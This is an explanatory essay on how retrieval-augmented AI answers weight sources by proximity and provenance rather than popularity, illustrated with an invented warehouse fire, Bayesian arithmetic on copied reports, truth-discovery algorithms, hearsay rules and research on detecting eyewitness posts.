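# Weighting sources by proximity and provenance in retrieval-augmented answers

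## How AI answers choose sources, and what makes a source well placed to know

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents that a search system has just fetched, as well as what it learned in training. ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) all work this way, and they usually cite some of the pages they used. The choice among fetched pages matters mainly when they disagree and the system has to decide which to follow. Much of the machinery for making that choice comes from ordinary web search, which gives a lot of weight to links and readership. A fire service's incident page may have few links or readers and still be the only page on the web whose author knows how many engines were sent.

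Whether an assistant can learn to favour the source that was in a position to know over the one that most people repeat depends partly on language models and partly on what being "in a position to know" means.

### A warehouse fire with five sources

Suppose a warehouse on the edge of a town catches fire on a weekday evening. (The fire is invented, and so are the sources.) By nine o'clock a search finds five accounts of it:

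- The fire service's incident page. The control room took the first call at 19:34, the first engine arrived at 19:43, and the service has sent six engines. It advises drivers to avoid Canal Street.
- The council's road notice. The council has closed Canal Street and Mill Lane until six in the morning. A line of background mentions three fire engines, the number when an officer drafted the notice.
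- A running account by a local newspaper reporter at the police cordon, who can count four engines from there and has talked to residents who heard bangs before they saw smoke.
- A story on a national news site, where someone in an office has rewritten news-agency copy. It has "about ten" engines and some closures "nearby".
- An anonymous post that thousands of people have shared. Its author calls the fire arson and claims that the engines took forty minutes.

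Four of these sources give four different numbers of engines. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, meaning that the retrieved documents contain incompatible answers to one question. A vote among the four would not resolve it, since no two agree. The fire service's number settles the question because the service sent the engines and logged them, while the reporter could see only one side of the building.

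Proximity is how directly a source has access to a particular fact. It comes in three forms. A source may have been present, as the reporter was at the cordon. It may keep the record, as the fire service keeps its call log. Or it may have made the fact true by its own decision, as the council did when it closed the road. The council's notice is close to being the closure itself rather than a report of it. A source can have two or all three forms of proximity to one fact and none to another.

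| Question | Best-placed source | Form of proximity | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many crews went? | Fire service | Decision and record | The page lags behind later dispatches |
| Which roads has the council closed? | Council | Decision | Police close another road on the spot |
| What did residents see? | Local reporter | Presence, at the cordon and with the witnesses | Three people do not speak for a street |
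| What caused the fire? | Nobody yet; investigators later | Examination of the site, then custody of the findings | Early guesses harden into fact |
| Was the response slow? | No single source | Record (call times) and presence (the wait) | The service has a stake in the answer |

The cause of the fire is difficult for a search system to handle. Being present helps little, since people who watched the flames did not necessarily see what started them. At nine o'clock, the right answer is that nobody knows. But the only page offering a cause is the anonymous post, so a system looking for text that answers the question will rate it highly relevant. The proximity of the post's author is unknown, which is different from low, because the author might be a night-shift worker who saw someone with a petrol can. A reader cannot tell, and the number of shares does not help.

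Whether the response was slow is even harder to settle, because the fire service has the best record of it but is also under criticism. Its log gives nine minutes from call to arrival. A resident may honestly say forty, counting from the first smell of smoke, before anyone had called. Calling the response slow also requires a standard of comparison, which neither the log nor the resident provides. A sensible answer would take the times from the fire service and the experience from the residents, without adopting either's verdict. Formal theories of testimony offer ways to weigh how directly a source knows something against its stake in the matter.

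### Popularity, authority and credibility

Popularity is how much people link to, read, follow or repeat a source. Authority is the standing a source has before anyone reads what it has published. Credibility is how far a source deserves belief, and it depends on competence and honesty. The fire service has authority on all five questions about the warehouse, and it has proximity on the number of crews and the call times. It is less credible on the last question because it has a reason to slant its answer, even though its access to the facts is just as good.

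The research literature separates these terms less clearly. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), a set of tests of whether language models can recognise authoritative sources, starts from the information scientist Patrick Wilson's idea of cognitive authority, which is that people give more trust to sources they recognise as knowledgeable. That idea is close to proximity, but the benchmark labels its 10,000 web domains using PageRank, which scores a page higher when other high-scoring pages link to it. It labels individual entities, which are basketball players, films and songs, by counting the language editions of Wikipedia that have an article on each. Both measures record popularity, so a model that does well on them has shown that it can tell which sources are prominent.

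*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) takes the term "credibility" from communication research, where source credibility means people's attitude towards the source of a message. In this sense, credibility is how much people believe a source, which can differ a good deal from how much they should believe it.

Unlike these measures, proximity depends on the fact at issue. A PageRank score, like most reputation scores, gives source *s* one weight, *w*(*s*), whatever the question. Proximity gives it a weight *w*(*s*, *f*) for each fact *f*. The two official pages about the warehouse both mention engines and roads, but no single ranking of them gets both answers right. If *w*(fire service) is larger, the system follows the fire service on both subjects, so it gets the engines right but misses Mill Lane. If *w*(council) is larger, it gets the roads right but wrongly reports three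 engines.

### From the open web to the cited page

An AI system can only rank pages it can fetch. Most sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists which automated programs (crawlers) may fetch their pages, though compliance is voluntary. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) sorted about 4,000 news and misinformation sites using ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, then read their robots.txt files. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the pages open to AI systems lean towards misinformation.

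The figure needs qualifying, because many of the 63 crawlers on their list gather training data and play no part in fetching pages for an answer. Sites block training crawlers more often than search crawlers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covered the 10,000 most popular websites. Among the 6,368 with a readable file, 16.8% barred OpenAI's training crawler and 6.7% barred the one that feeds ChatGPT's search. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports a wider gap among customers of the network company Cloudflare, of whom 17% block training and under 1% refuse search. Reputable news sites seem stricter than the web at large. In the data of Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, between 40 and 50% of them barred ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user's question calls for it.

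Licensing deals can restore some of this access. Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, has since May 2026 barred every bot that is not on its list of exceptions, as Deck (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. The list includes three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers bar bots by default, but they include Reuters, whose stories many other newsrooms rewrite. For *Revealed* (2026), the think tank Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) put 100 news queries to four AI tools. The *Guardian*, which has a licence with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The BBC, which has tried to keep AI companies from using its content, appeared in none, though Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5%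 of the queries that produced an overview. The test was small, and the licence cannot fully explain the result, since the *Guardian* also appeared most often in Google's Gemini, at 53%.

A page can appear in Google's AI answers only if it is in Google's search index and eligible for a text preview, and the site's owner has not opted out of the AI features. *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), from Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, gave Google until 3 December 2026 to let publishers withhold their pages from AI answers without ranking lower in ordinary search results.

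Popular sources have more bargaining power at this stage, because a national newspaper has an archive worth paying for and most town newspapers do not. If the town paper covering the warehouse fire blocks the crawler, the assistant loses the residents' accounts, which no later step can recover, and has to use the national rewrite instead. The company behind an assistant could also take account of what sources know at this stage, by seeking access to whoever holds the records. Councils and fire services would presumably be glad to give it.

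The next step is the search. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the system rewrites a question into one or more queries, may send them to outside search providers, and follows up with narrower ones after reviewing the first results. It may also add the user's rough location. Google's version, "query fan-out", issues several related queries at once. This step gets less attention than ranking, but it may be the easiest place to use knowledge of the source. A query for "warehouse fire" finds news stories, while a model that first works out who would have closed the road can search for the council's notice by name.

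OpenAI says only that its ranking uses "multiple factors". Google lists its main ranking systems, and its core systems still include PageRank, a measure of popularity based on links, though it has changed a lot since the 1990s. Several other systems favour sources close to the facts. One aims to rank original reporting above pages that merely cite it, another finds local news outlets, and a third shows updates from the authorities during a disaster. Google also advises site owners to publish first-hand material rather than recycle what others have written. Nobody outside the company can see how much weight each system gets when they conflict, as they would over a little-read local report and a much-linked national one. Since June 2026, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) has obliged Google to rank by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI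 features, and to be open about how it does so. This may reveal some of the weighting, but the requirement does not oblige Google to favour proximity, and a count of links is also an objective criterion.

A search returns more pages than the model can use, so many systems add a reranker, a program that scores the candidates again and keeps the best few. Rerankers usually score pages by relevance to the question. Yao and colleagues instead had a language model score the authority of the ten pages collected for each of 120 yes/no questions, and the system's answers became more accurate when it kept only the top scorers. Their questions covered subjects such as medicine, where a famous clinic is likely to be a reliable source. Authority scores of that kind wouldn't help with a question about the closure of Mill Lane, but a reranker could usefully check which page's publisher had made the decision.

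The surviving passages then go into the model's context, the text it processes before writing. Five national sites that have each rewritten the same agency story can fill five places there and leave none for the council. Google's ordinary search removes near-duplicates but keeps the page it ranks as most relevant, which may not be the original, and it may not detect that a thorough rewrite is a duplicate. If a passage doesn't come with its publisher, author and time of writing, the model has almost no basis for assessing how the author could have known the information.

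When the model writes an answer from the material it has received, popularity can influence the result even if every earlier step kept it out. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting statements about invented people and things, with invented sources attached. The models tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. They also ranked government sources above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals. That ranking would work well enough for the warehouse, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse it, so a much-copied post could win. These models are older than the ones behind current assistants, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

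Last, the system attaches citations. In an earlier version of *AI features and your website*, Google explained that its models identify further supporting pages while generating the response, so a link may point to a page that agrees with a sentence but was not its source. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google began to show first-hand perspectives from public discussions in its AI answers. This display choice favours people who were present or who say they were.

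### The provenance of a file and of a claim

Provenance is the record of where something came from and what happened to it on the way. A file and a claim in it can have completely different provenances.

Suppose the anonymous post includes a photograph of the burning warehouse. Under C2PA, a technical standard for signed provenance data, a camera or editing program can attach a signed statement of the file's origin and later edits. If the signature checks out, a reader has good reason to think that a particular device produced the picture and that any later changes would have left a trace. But the signature is not evidence for the caption's claim of arson, which could be a guess even if the photograph is genuine.

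The number of engines began as six in the control room's log. The fire service put it on the incident page, a press officer perhaps read it out to the agency, the agency added some vehicles from a neighbouring county, and the national site rounded the total to "about ten". People retyped the number at nearly every stage, and a signature is lost when content is retyped. If five national sites now carry "about ten", a system should count them as one source, because they copied the number and did not confirm it independently. The system can trace the number back to the control room through the words "according to the fire service", provided that whoever rewrote the story left them in.

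## What theory says about weighing witnesses, records and copies

Counting five copied reports as one can change which answer a system ought to believe. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, shows by how much. In its simplest form:

*odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a source would report a claim if it were true, divided by the chance that it would report the claim if it were false. A source that would publish the claim either way has a ratio of 1, so its report doesn't change the odds that the claim is true, however many readers it has. A source repeating itself doesn't change the odds either, although Schuster and colleagues found that repetition does sway language models.

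Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand. A witness who is right 90% of the time gives one answer, and three websites that are each right 70% of the time give the other. The witness's likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and each site's is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. If the sites found out independently, their ratios multiply to 12.7, and their answer has about a 59% chance of being right. If all three copied one report, the pages might look exactly the same, but only one ratio of 2.3 counts, and the witness's answer has about a 79% chance of being right.

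Philosophers disagree about whether a copy should carry any weight. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warns novices against relying on head counts when experts disagree, since some of the experts may only be following others. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions can never add anything. Careful editing supports Coady's view. Suppose an editor rings the fire service before running agency copy, and so runs 80% of the agency's true reports but only 40% of its false ones. The odds that a report is true double when this editor runs it. Two such editors, copying the same report after separate checks, would bring the three sites back level with the witness.

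| How the three sites got their answer | Sites' combined ratio | Witness's ratio | Chance that the witness is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each found out independently | 12.7 | 9 | 41% |
| Two share a report, the third is independent | 5.4 | 9 | 62% |
| All three share one report | 2.3 | 9 | 79% |
| Two copied the third, each after a check | 9.3 | 9 | 49% |

### Being believed and being in a position to know

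The arithmetic needs a figure for each source, and a search system doesn't start with one. Research on credibility may not supply it, because the experiment behind much of that research measured how a source's name affects readers. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and varied the name at the bottom. Some students read that a nuclear submarine was feasible (or that it wasn't) under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others read the same text under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. The main analysis used 61 students, who each read four articles. Opinions moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of readings when the name was one that most students trusted, compared with 6.6% when it was one they distrusted. The students learned the facts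 equally well from both.

The results behind these averages varied a lot. Oppenheimer moved a net 36% of readings and *Pravda* none, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. After four weeks the overall gap had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss thought readers had stopped connecting the content with its source. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, later research found this delayed rise less reliable than it first seemed, though a 2004 synthesis confirmed it under some conditions, such as when people had thought hard about the message when they first read it.

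The experiment measured how far readers believed a source. Since the articles were identical, it could not show which source deserved belief.

Patrick Wilson came closer to the question of proximity in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983), which introduced the concept of cognitive authority. Philosophers had concentrated on what people learn from direct experience, while Wilson was interested in the much larger body of beliefs that people take on someone else's word. *Patrick Wilson* (White, 2019) explains that cognitive authority is influence that a person would consciously recognise as proper. It holds only within a sphere, which may be as wide as genetics or as narrow as the stamps of Antigua. Wilson also separated expertise from authority, since the last person on earth could be an expert in survival but would have nobody to be an authority for. In an earlier book, he had pointed out that someone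 who reports which works on Cretan history the experts rate most highly is reporting the works' popularity among experts, not evaluating them.

Readers can seldom test an authority's knowledge directly, so they use indirect tests. *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information* (Rieh, 2009) lists the four that Wilson described: the standing of the author, the standing of the publisher, the type of text (people trust a dictionary without knowing who compiled it), and whether the content seems plausible. A national newspaper's account of the warehouse fire would pass all four, but none of them shows how the author learned a particular fact. Wilson also remarked that people know what their jobs require them to know, which is more useful here because it gives a reason to search for the council's road notice by name.

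Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues tested a Bayesian model of testimony in a legal setting. The model treats a witness's trustworthiness and access to accurate information as separate quantities. It fitted participants' ratings of guilt well in two studies of about 100 people each (R² of 0.87 and 0.70), which suggests that people weigh both.

A simplified model shows why access and honesty can't replace each other. Let *a* be the chance that a source has access to the fact and *h* the chance that it is honest, and suppose a source lacking either guesses at random between two answers. The likelihood ratio is then (1 + *ah*) ÷ (1 − *ah*). With both at 0.9, it is 9.5. For a scrupulous newspaper with *h* at 0.99 but *a* at only 0.2, it is 1.5, so honesty adds very little when a source wasn't in a position to know. The guessing assumption is crude and fails for sources with a stake in the answer.

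### Links as votes

Cognitive authority can pass from one person to another. In Rieh's account of Wilson, one can trust those who are trusted by the people one trusts. PageRank, which Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998, applies a similar rule to web links:

*PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)*

*PR(p)* is the score of page *p*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*. Each linking page divides its score equally among its *L(q)* outgoing links. The constant *d* is usually 0.85. Since every score depends on others, a computer starts with equal scores and recalculates until they stop changing. A page's final score is the share of time a person would spend there if they clicked a random link 85% of the time and jumped to a random page the other 15%. A link from a page with a score of 0.001 and 50 outgoing links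 adds 0.85 × 0.001 ÷ 50, or 0.000017.

The formula doesn't take into account what a page says or how its author found out. A link from somebody ridiculing a page adds as much to its score as a link from somebody relying on it. An incident page published ten minutes ago has no links to it, so it gets the minimum score, (1 − *d*)/*N*. Yao and colleagues avoided this by scoring whole domains, but then every page on a council's site gets the same score. They regard ignoring content as an advantage, and it may be one for a general measure of prominence. Prominence can also be indirect evidence of accuracy if people tend to link to pages that turned out to be right, but whether they do is an empirical question.

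### Working out who is accurate from who agrees

The alternative is to judge sources by the truth of what they publish. This is circular, because a system needs to know which sources are accurate before it can tell which claims are true. Truth-discovery algorithms deal with the circle by going round it repeatedly:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, say 80%.
2. For each question, calculate the probability of each answer from the accuracy of the sources that give it.
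3. Reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) uses Bayes's theorem for the second step and accounts for the number of possible false answers. If a question has *n* possible false answers, a source of accuracy *A* has a weight of *nA* ÷ (1 − *A*). Agreement counts for more when *n* is large, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. With five possible false answers instead of one, the three sites from the earlier example would have a 97% chance of being right if they were independent and 19% if they had copied. Mistaking copies for independent reports is therefore far more harmful on a question like the number of fire engines than on a yes-or-no question. But the formula assumes that all false answers are equally likely,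 and people who guess at numbers tend to pick round ones.

The algorithm detects copying by looking for shared mistakes. Take two sources that are each 70% accurate, on questions with ten possible false answers. If they are independent, they give the same false answer 0.9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 10). If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, they do so about 24% of the time, which is 27 times as often. Shared true answers are much weaker evidence of copying, since they occur 49% of the time if the sources are independent and 66% if one copies. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) adds a second sign. If a source's accuracy on the items it shares with another source differs greatly from its accuracy on its other items, it probably copied the shared ones.

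The algorithm then discounts a suspected copier's vote without removing it, because a copier may have gathered some of its information independently. If copying is certain and copiers are assumed to copy 80% of their material, the three sites in the earlier example have 1.24 votes between them. The witness then has a 76% chance of winning, close to the 79% for pure copying. Dong and colleagues look for copying from the first round. Otherwise, a much-copied source wins the early votes, the algorithm treats its errors as true, and its copiers seem to agree with it only because they are all correct.

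They tested this on author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online bookshops, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. A plain majority vote got 71% of the lists right. Estimating each shop's accuracy raised this to 79%, while detecting copying alone raised it to 83%. Doing both, and allowing for near-identical spellings, raised it to 89%. In this market, being copied was a poor guide to accuracy. The ten shops with the most apparent copiers were large, but several were inaccurate. The most copied one listed 1,024 books with an estimated accuracy of 55%, and a vote among those ten alone would have been right only 58% of the time.

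Copying is harder to detect in news. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work when sources copy from a good source. A news agency is usually right, so the newspapers that reprint its stories share few errors and look independent. When the agency gets a number wrong, the algorithm counts the error once for every newspaper that prints it. A breaking story also has no history of answers to compare. Attributions and long runs of identical text would be better evidence of copying than statistics.

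Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied the alternating method at web scale. Their software extracted 2.8 billion simple statements, such as a person's nationality, and used them to score 119 million pages. Since the software misread pages more often than the pages were wrong, the model estimated the two kinds of error separately. For 2,000 randomly chosen websites, the accuracy scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank in the upper half of the scale.

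That is good evidence that popularity and accuracy are different things, but weaker evidence that an algorithm can find the best source for a local fact. The method relies on many pages stating the same fact, and only one page on the web might mention the closure of Mill Lane. It also scores a page or site as a whole, so the score is still a single weight *w*(*s*), though a much better one than a count of links. Designers of retrieval-augmented systems have since borrowed the idea of estimating reliability from agreement, and their systems have the same two limits.

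### Courts and intelligence officers

Courts' rules on second-hand reports depend much more on proximity. Under the hearsay rule, a party generally cannot use a statement made outside the courtroom to prove that its content is true, because nobody can question the person who made it. The US Federal Rules of Evidence make exceptions for a description that someone gave while watching an event and for a public office's record of its own activities. They also admit a business record if a person with knowledge made it at or near the time and making such records was regular practice. If a document repeats somebody else's statement, the document and the statement must each be justified separately. The fire service's call log would have a good chance of being admitted, but a national website's rewrite of agency copy would almost certainly be excluded.

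Excluding second-hand reports would be too strict for a search assistant, which often has nothing else to go on. A closer model is the civil courts of England and Wales, which since the Civil Evidence Act 1995 have admitted hearsay and left the judge to decide its weight. The Act lists factors to consider, including whether the original statement was made at the time of the event, whether the report has passed through several people, whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent, and whether the statement is an edited account. Most of these factors concern a single claim and how it was passed on, so a system could try to identify them from the text of a page but not from the publisher's reputation.

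Intelligence officers use a more compact method, the Admiralty system, which began in British naval intelligence and which NATO still uses. An officer gives each report a letter for the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the officer cannot judge. A usually reliable source with an unlikely story might get B5, and the anonymous post about arson would get F6. A single score between 0 and 1 can't make these distinctions, since 0.5 could describe a source with a mixed record or one with no record.

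The earlier arithmetic shows two weaknesses in the system. "Confirmed" means little if the confirming sources copied, and the letter reflects a source's general record more than its access to the particular fact. British police forces use a variant that partly fixes the second problem. Its grade for the information records whether the source knows it directly or indirectly, which comes close to grading each claim's proximity.

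### When the closest source is wrong

Eyewitnesses make mistakes. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students who heard the word "smashed" in the question gave an average of about 41 miles per hour, while those who heard "contacted" gave about 32. In a second experiment, the film showed no broken glass, but a week later 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered seeing some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

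This is a serious objection to trusting witnesses in general, but a weaker one to weighting them fact by fact. Someone at a police cordon can reliably report whether tape blocks the street, but not how many minutes passed before help came. Using a more distant source doesn't by itself correct the error, because a rewritten story that depends on a mistaken witness repeats the mistake. A distant source does better when it has gathered evidence that no witness had. An inquiry that compares forty statements with the call log may be more reliable than anyone who was there, and a system that always preferred the eyewitness would get this wrong. The inquiry deserves weight because it combines independent reports, and the three sites deserved weight for a similar reason when they had not copied.

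Early official counts change as well. After the Grenfell Tower fire in London in June 2017, police confirmed six deaths on the first morning, and two weeks later they put the number of dead or missing at around 80. The final toll was 72. The first figure was correct as a count of confirmed deaths but far too low as a total, so a system has to keep the qualification along with the number. It also has to keep the time, because a newspaper story from this afternoon may be a better guide than an official page last updated this morning, even if the newspaper got its figure from the same office. The weight therefore needs a third term, *w*(*s*, *f*, *t*), for the date of the source's information. Majority voting handles changing facts worse, because superseded figures have had longer to spread. The bookshop algorithm assumes that facts don't change.

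The hardest cases involve officials with an interest in the answer. In 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield led to the deaths of 97 people. Few sources could have had better access to the facts than the police, but their commander said that fans had forced open a gate that he had in fact ordered officers to open. An independent panel reported in 2012 that 164 statements had been substantially amended, 116 of them to remove or alter comments unfavourable to the police.

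Likelihood ratios partly address this. Suppose that a fire service calls its response prompt 98% of the time when it was prompt and 70% of the time when it was slow. Its claim of a prompt response then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, which makes it weak evidence. If the same service admits that it was slow, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.02, or 15, so the admission is stronger evidence than the 90% witness's testimony. American courts make a similar distinction in the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's own interest. The value of the fire service's testimony depends on which answer it gives, so a single weight for the service would miss this difference.

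Hillsborough also shows the limit of this reply. When an organisation can alter its own records, its interest affects the log as well as the press release. A system that reads only the organisation's pages cannot detect this, so it needs a record that someone else keeps, such as the ambulance service's call times or a resident's video with a reliable timestamp.

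## Tests of whether models can recognise witnesses and rate sources

Before a system can give extra weight to a resident's video or an ambulance service's log, it has to recognise one. Researchers test this by having people label posts, articles or websites and then checking how often a program gives the same labels. The meaning of a score therefore depends on what the labels record. Some record whether somebody was at the scene, or how a person quoted in the news came to know something, while others record how prominent or well regarded a website is.

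### Finding people at the scene

The oldest of these tests date from the years when reporters and rescue services watched Twitter to learn what was happening. *Finding and assessing social media information sources in the context of journalism* (2012) describes Seriously Rapid Source Review, a tool that Nicholas Diakopoulos, Munmun De Choudhury and Mor Naaman built to help journalists find sources during breaking news. It sorted accounts into organisations, journalists and ordinary people. Reporters could filter posts by these groups, according to *Rapidly Verifying the Credibility of Information Sources on Twitter*, an iRevolution blog post about the tool. The tool also marked possible eyewitnesses by checking whether a post contained any of 741 words from categories such as seeing, hearing and feeling.

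*Mining Social Media for Newsgathering* (Zubiaga, 2018) gives the tool's precision (the share of its alarms that are right) as 0.89 and its recall (the share of real cases it finds) as 0.32. Reports differ on whether these figures describe the sorting of accounts or the eyewitness rule. Either way, the tool missed about two-thirds of what it was looking for. Its designers thought this acceptable because a reporter needs a few reliable people to contact, not a complete list.

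The word list did much worse when other researchers tried it. Fang, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2016), in *Witness Identification in Twitter*, applied it to 12 kinds of event and got an average F-score of 31.5%. (The F-score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.) Scores ranged from 65.8% for river floods to 1.8% for tornadoes.

Starbird, Muzny and Palen (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, looked at how other people reacted to posts rather than at the posts' wording. They studied the first days of Occupy Wall Street, the protest that began in New York in September 2011. They read the posts of 2,385 users and identified 106 who were at the protest and sharing information from it. Location data would have been little help, because only 124 of the 53,296 users in their full collection had attached a location to a post.

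A standard classifier reached 95.6% accuracy in a preliminary trial by labelling almost everyone absent, but it found fewer than 5% of the people who were present. The researchers then weighted each missed person about 21 times as heavily as a false alarm. The new classifier found 72 of the 106 people present (68%), but it also wrongly flagged 508 others. About 12% of the users it flagged were therefore present, compared with 4.5% of users picked at random.

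The clues it used complicate the contrast between popularity and proximity. People at the protest gained a median of 20 followers during the study, compared with 3 for everyone else. They also received more retweets relative to their initial follower count. Starbird and Palen's earlier study of the 2011 protests in Egypt found that, among highly retweeted accounts, those that already had many followers were less likely to belong to people on the ground. A sudden rise in attention to an obscure account can therefore suggest that its owner is at the scene, while a large existing audience, if anything, suggests that the owner is elsewhere.

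A search system could use that difference, but only after other users had found and shared the witness's post. A resident who posted from the edge of the warehouse fire two minutes ago has no retweets. The system would probably flag the anonymous post about arson, which thousands of people shared. Zubiaga similarly criticises source-finding methods for tending to pick out accounts with many followers or frequent posts and overlook witnesses who have neither.

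In *Finding Eyewitness Tweets During Crises*, Morstatter, Lubold and colleagues (2014) tried to identify eyewitness posts from their language alone, which is available as soon as a post is published. They collected posts from the hours after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 and from Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Their classifier used single words, word pairs and grammatical patterns to predict which posts came from within about 20 kilometres of the centre of each event. On test data in which half the posts came from inside that area, its best F-scores were 0.83 for Boston and 0.88 for Sandy.

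These labels record only location, despite the paper's title. A Boston post sent from 15 kilometres away from the finish line counts as a success even if it is unrelated to the event. Some useful phrases, such as "I'm safe", do suggest a person close to danger. But the most useful single word for Sandy was the name of one Twitter account, which would not help in another storm.

The method still found valuable information in posts without location data. It picked out 739 from the first two hours after Sandy's landfall, many of them about flooding in Hoboken, New Jersey, which had not stood out in the posts with location data.

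Fang and colleagues came closer to labelling proximity. They collected 119,101 posts about 28 events, removed retweets and posts that mentioned a news agency, and had two people label the remaining 72,852. A post counted as a witness account if its writer had observed the event, felt its effects, or passed on what somebody else had seen, as in "my brother just witnessed a head on head car crash". Even these labels therefore mix firsthand accounts with hearsay.

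Photographs may be better evidence than text that someone witnessed an event. Zubiaga describes a study in which a classifier using image features identified witness accounts with a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 0.943, compared with 0.803 and 0.588 using text features. The study covered only posts with location data, which are a small share of all posts, and a classifier of this kind doesn't check whether the person who posted a picture took it.

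### What rarity does to a detector

Fang and colleagues found 401 witness posts and 118,700 others, so about one post in 300 came from a witness. The share depended on how many people had been nearby. It was 138 in 31,313 for posts about bombings and one in 3,318 for posts about a landslide in a sparsely populated area.

Their best classifier averaged an F-score of 89.7% on kinds of event it hadn't seen in training. But before the test, they had repeated each witness post ten times and cut the other posts to the same number. The landslide score of 85.5% therefore seems to depend on ten copies of one post. Balancing the data this way makes training easier, but the scores then don't show how well the classifier would perform in use.

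Suppose a detector catches 90% of witness posts (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of the others (its specificity). If 0.3% of 100,000 posts come from witnesses, the detector finds 270 of those 300 and raises 4,985 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms are right. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which makes it stronger evidence than the testimony of a witness who is right 90% of the time. But the odds that a post comes from a witness are 1 to 332 before an alarm and only 18 to 332 after it.

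| Share of posts or pages from people with access | An example of that share | Alarms that are right | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Balanced test data | 95% | 0.92 |
| 10% | One page among ten search results | 67% | 0.77 |
| 4.5% | The Occupy Wall Street sample | 46% | 0.61 |
| 2.1% | Posts from the Boston region | 28% | 0.43 |
| 0.3% | Witness posts about disasters | 5% | 0.10 |

The detector is the same in every row. Its F-score falls from 0.92 to 0.10 only because the items it is meant to detect become rarer.

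The published classifiers also become less precise when few posts come from the region. The best Boston classifier found 81% of the posts from inside the region, with a precision of 86% on balanced data, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the posts from elsewhere. In the full collection, where 2.1% of posts came from the region, only about 11% of the posts it flagged would have been correct. The equivalent figure for Sandy is about 31%. Morstatter and colleagues were aware of the imbalance and also reported a measure that doesn't depend on it. That measure allows a fair comparison between classifiers, but a rescue service can't tell from it how many flagged posts to believe.

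Fang and colleagues also ran their classifier on a live stream of 7.5 million posts, and it flagged 47,254 (0.63%) as witness accounts. Most of these were probably false positives, because the share was nearly twice what they had found in searches about known disasters, and most posts in a live stream have nothing to do with a disaster.

The detector would need a specificity of about 99.7% for half its alarms to be right at a prevalence of 0.3%. Adding a second, independent clue, also with a likelihood ratio of 18, would bring the share of correct alarms to 49%. Starbird and colleagues recommended combining their crowd signals with the text of posts and wanted a person to check the results.

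A search assistant has an easier job than a reporter watching all of Twitter, because it may read just ten pages that a search has already matched to the warehouse fire. If one of them comes from somebody with direct access, an alarm from the same detector has about a two in three chance of being right. The rarity of witnesses is therefore a serious problem when searching social media for them, but a much smaller one when checking a short list of results.

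Language models can consider the meaning of a whole post, which should reduce false alarms. But a good score on crisis posts doesn't necessarily show this, because the task may not have been to recognise witnesses. McDaniel, Scheele and Liu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, gave posts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without any training examples. The models had to decide whether each post was informative in a humanitarian context and which of 16 humanitarian classes it fitted. Their performance varied so much between datasets that the researchers questioned the quality of the data.

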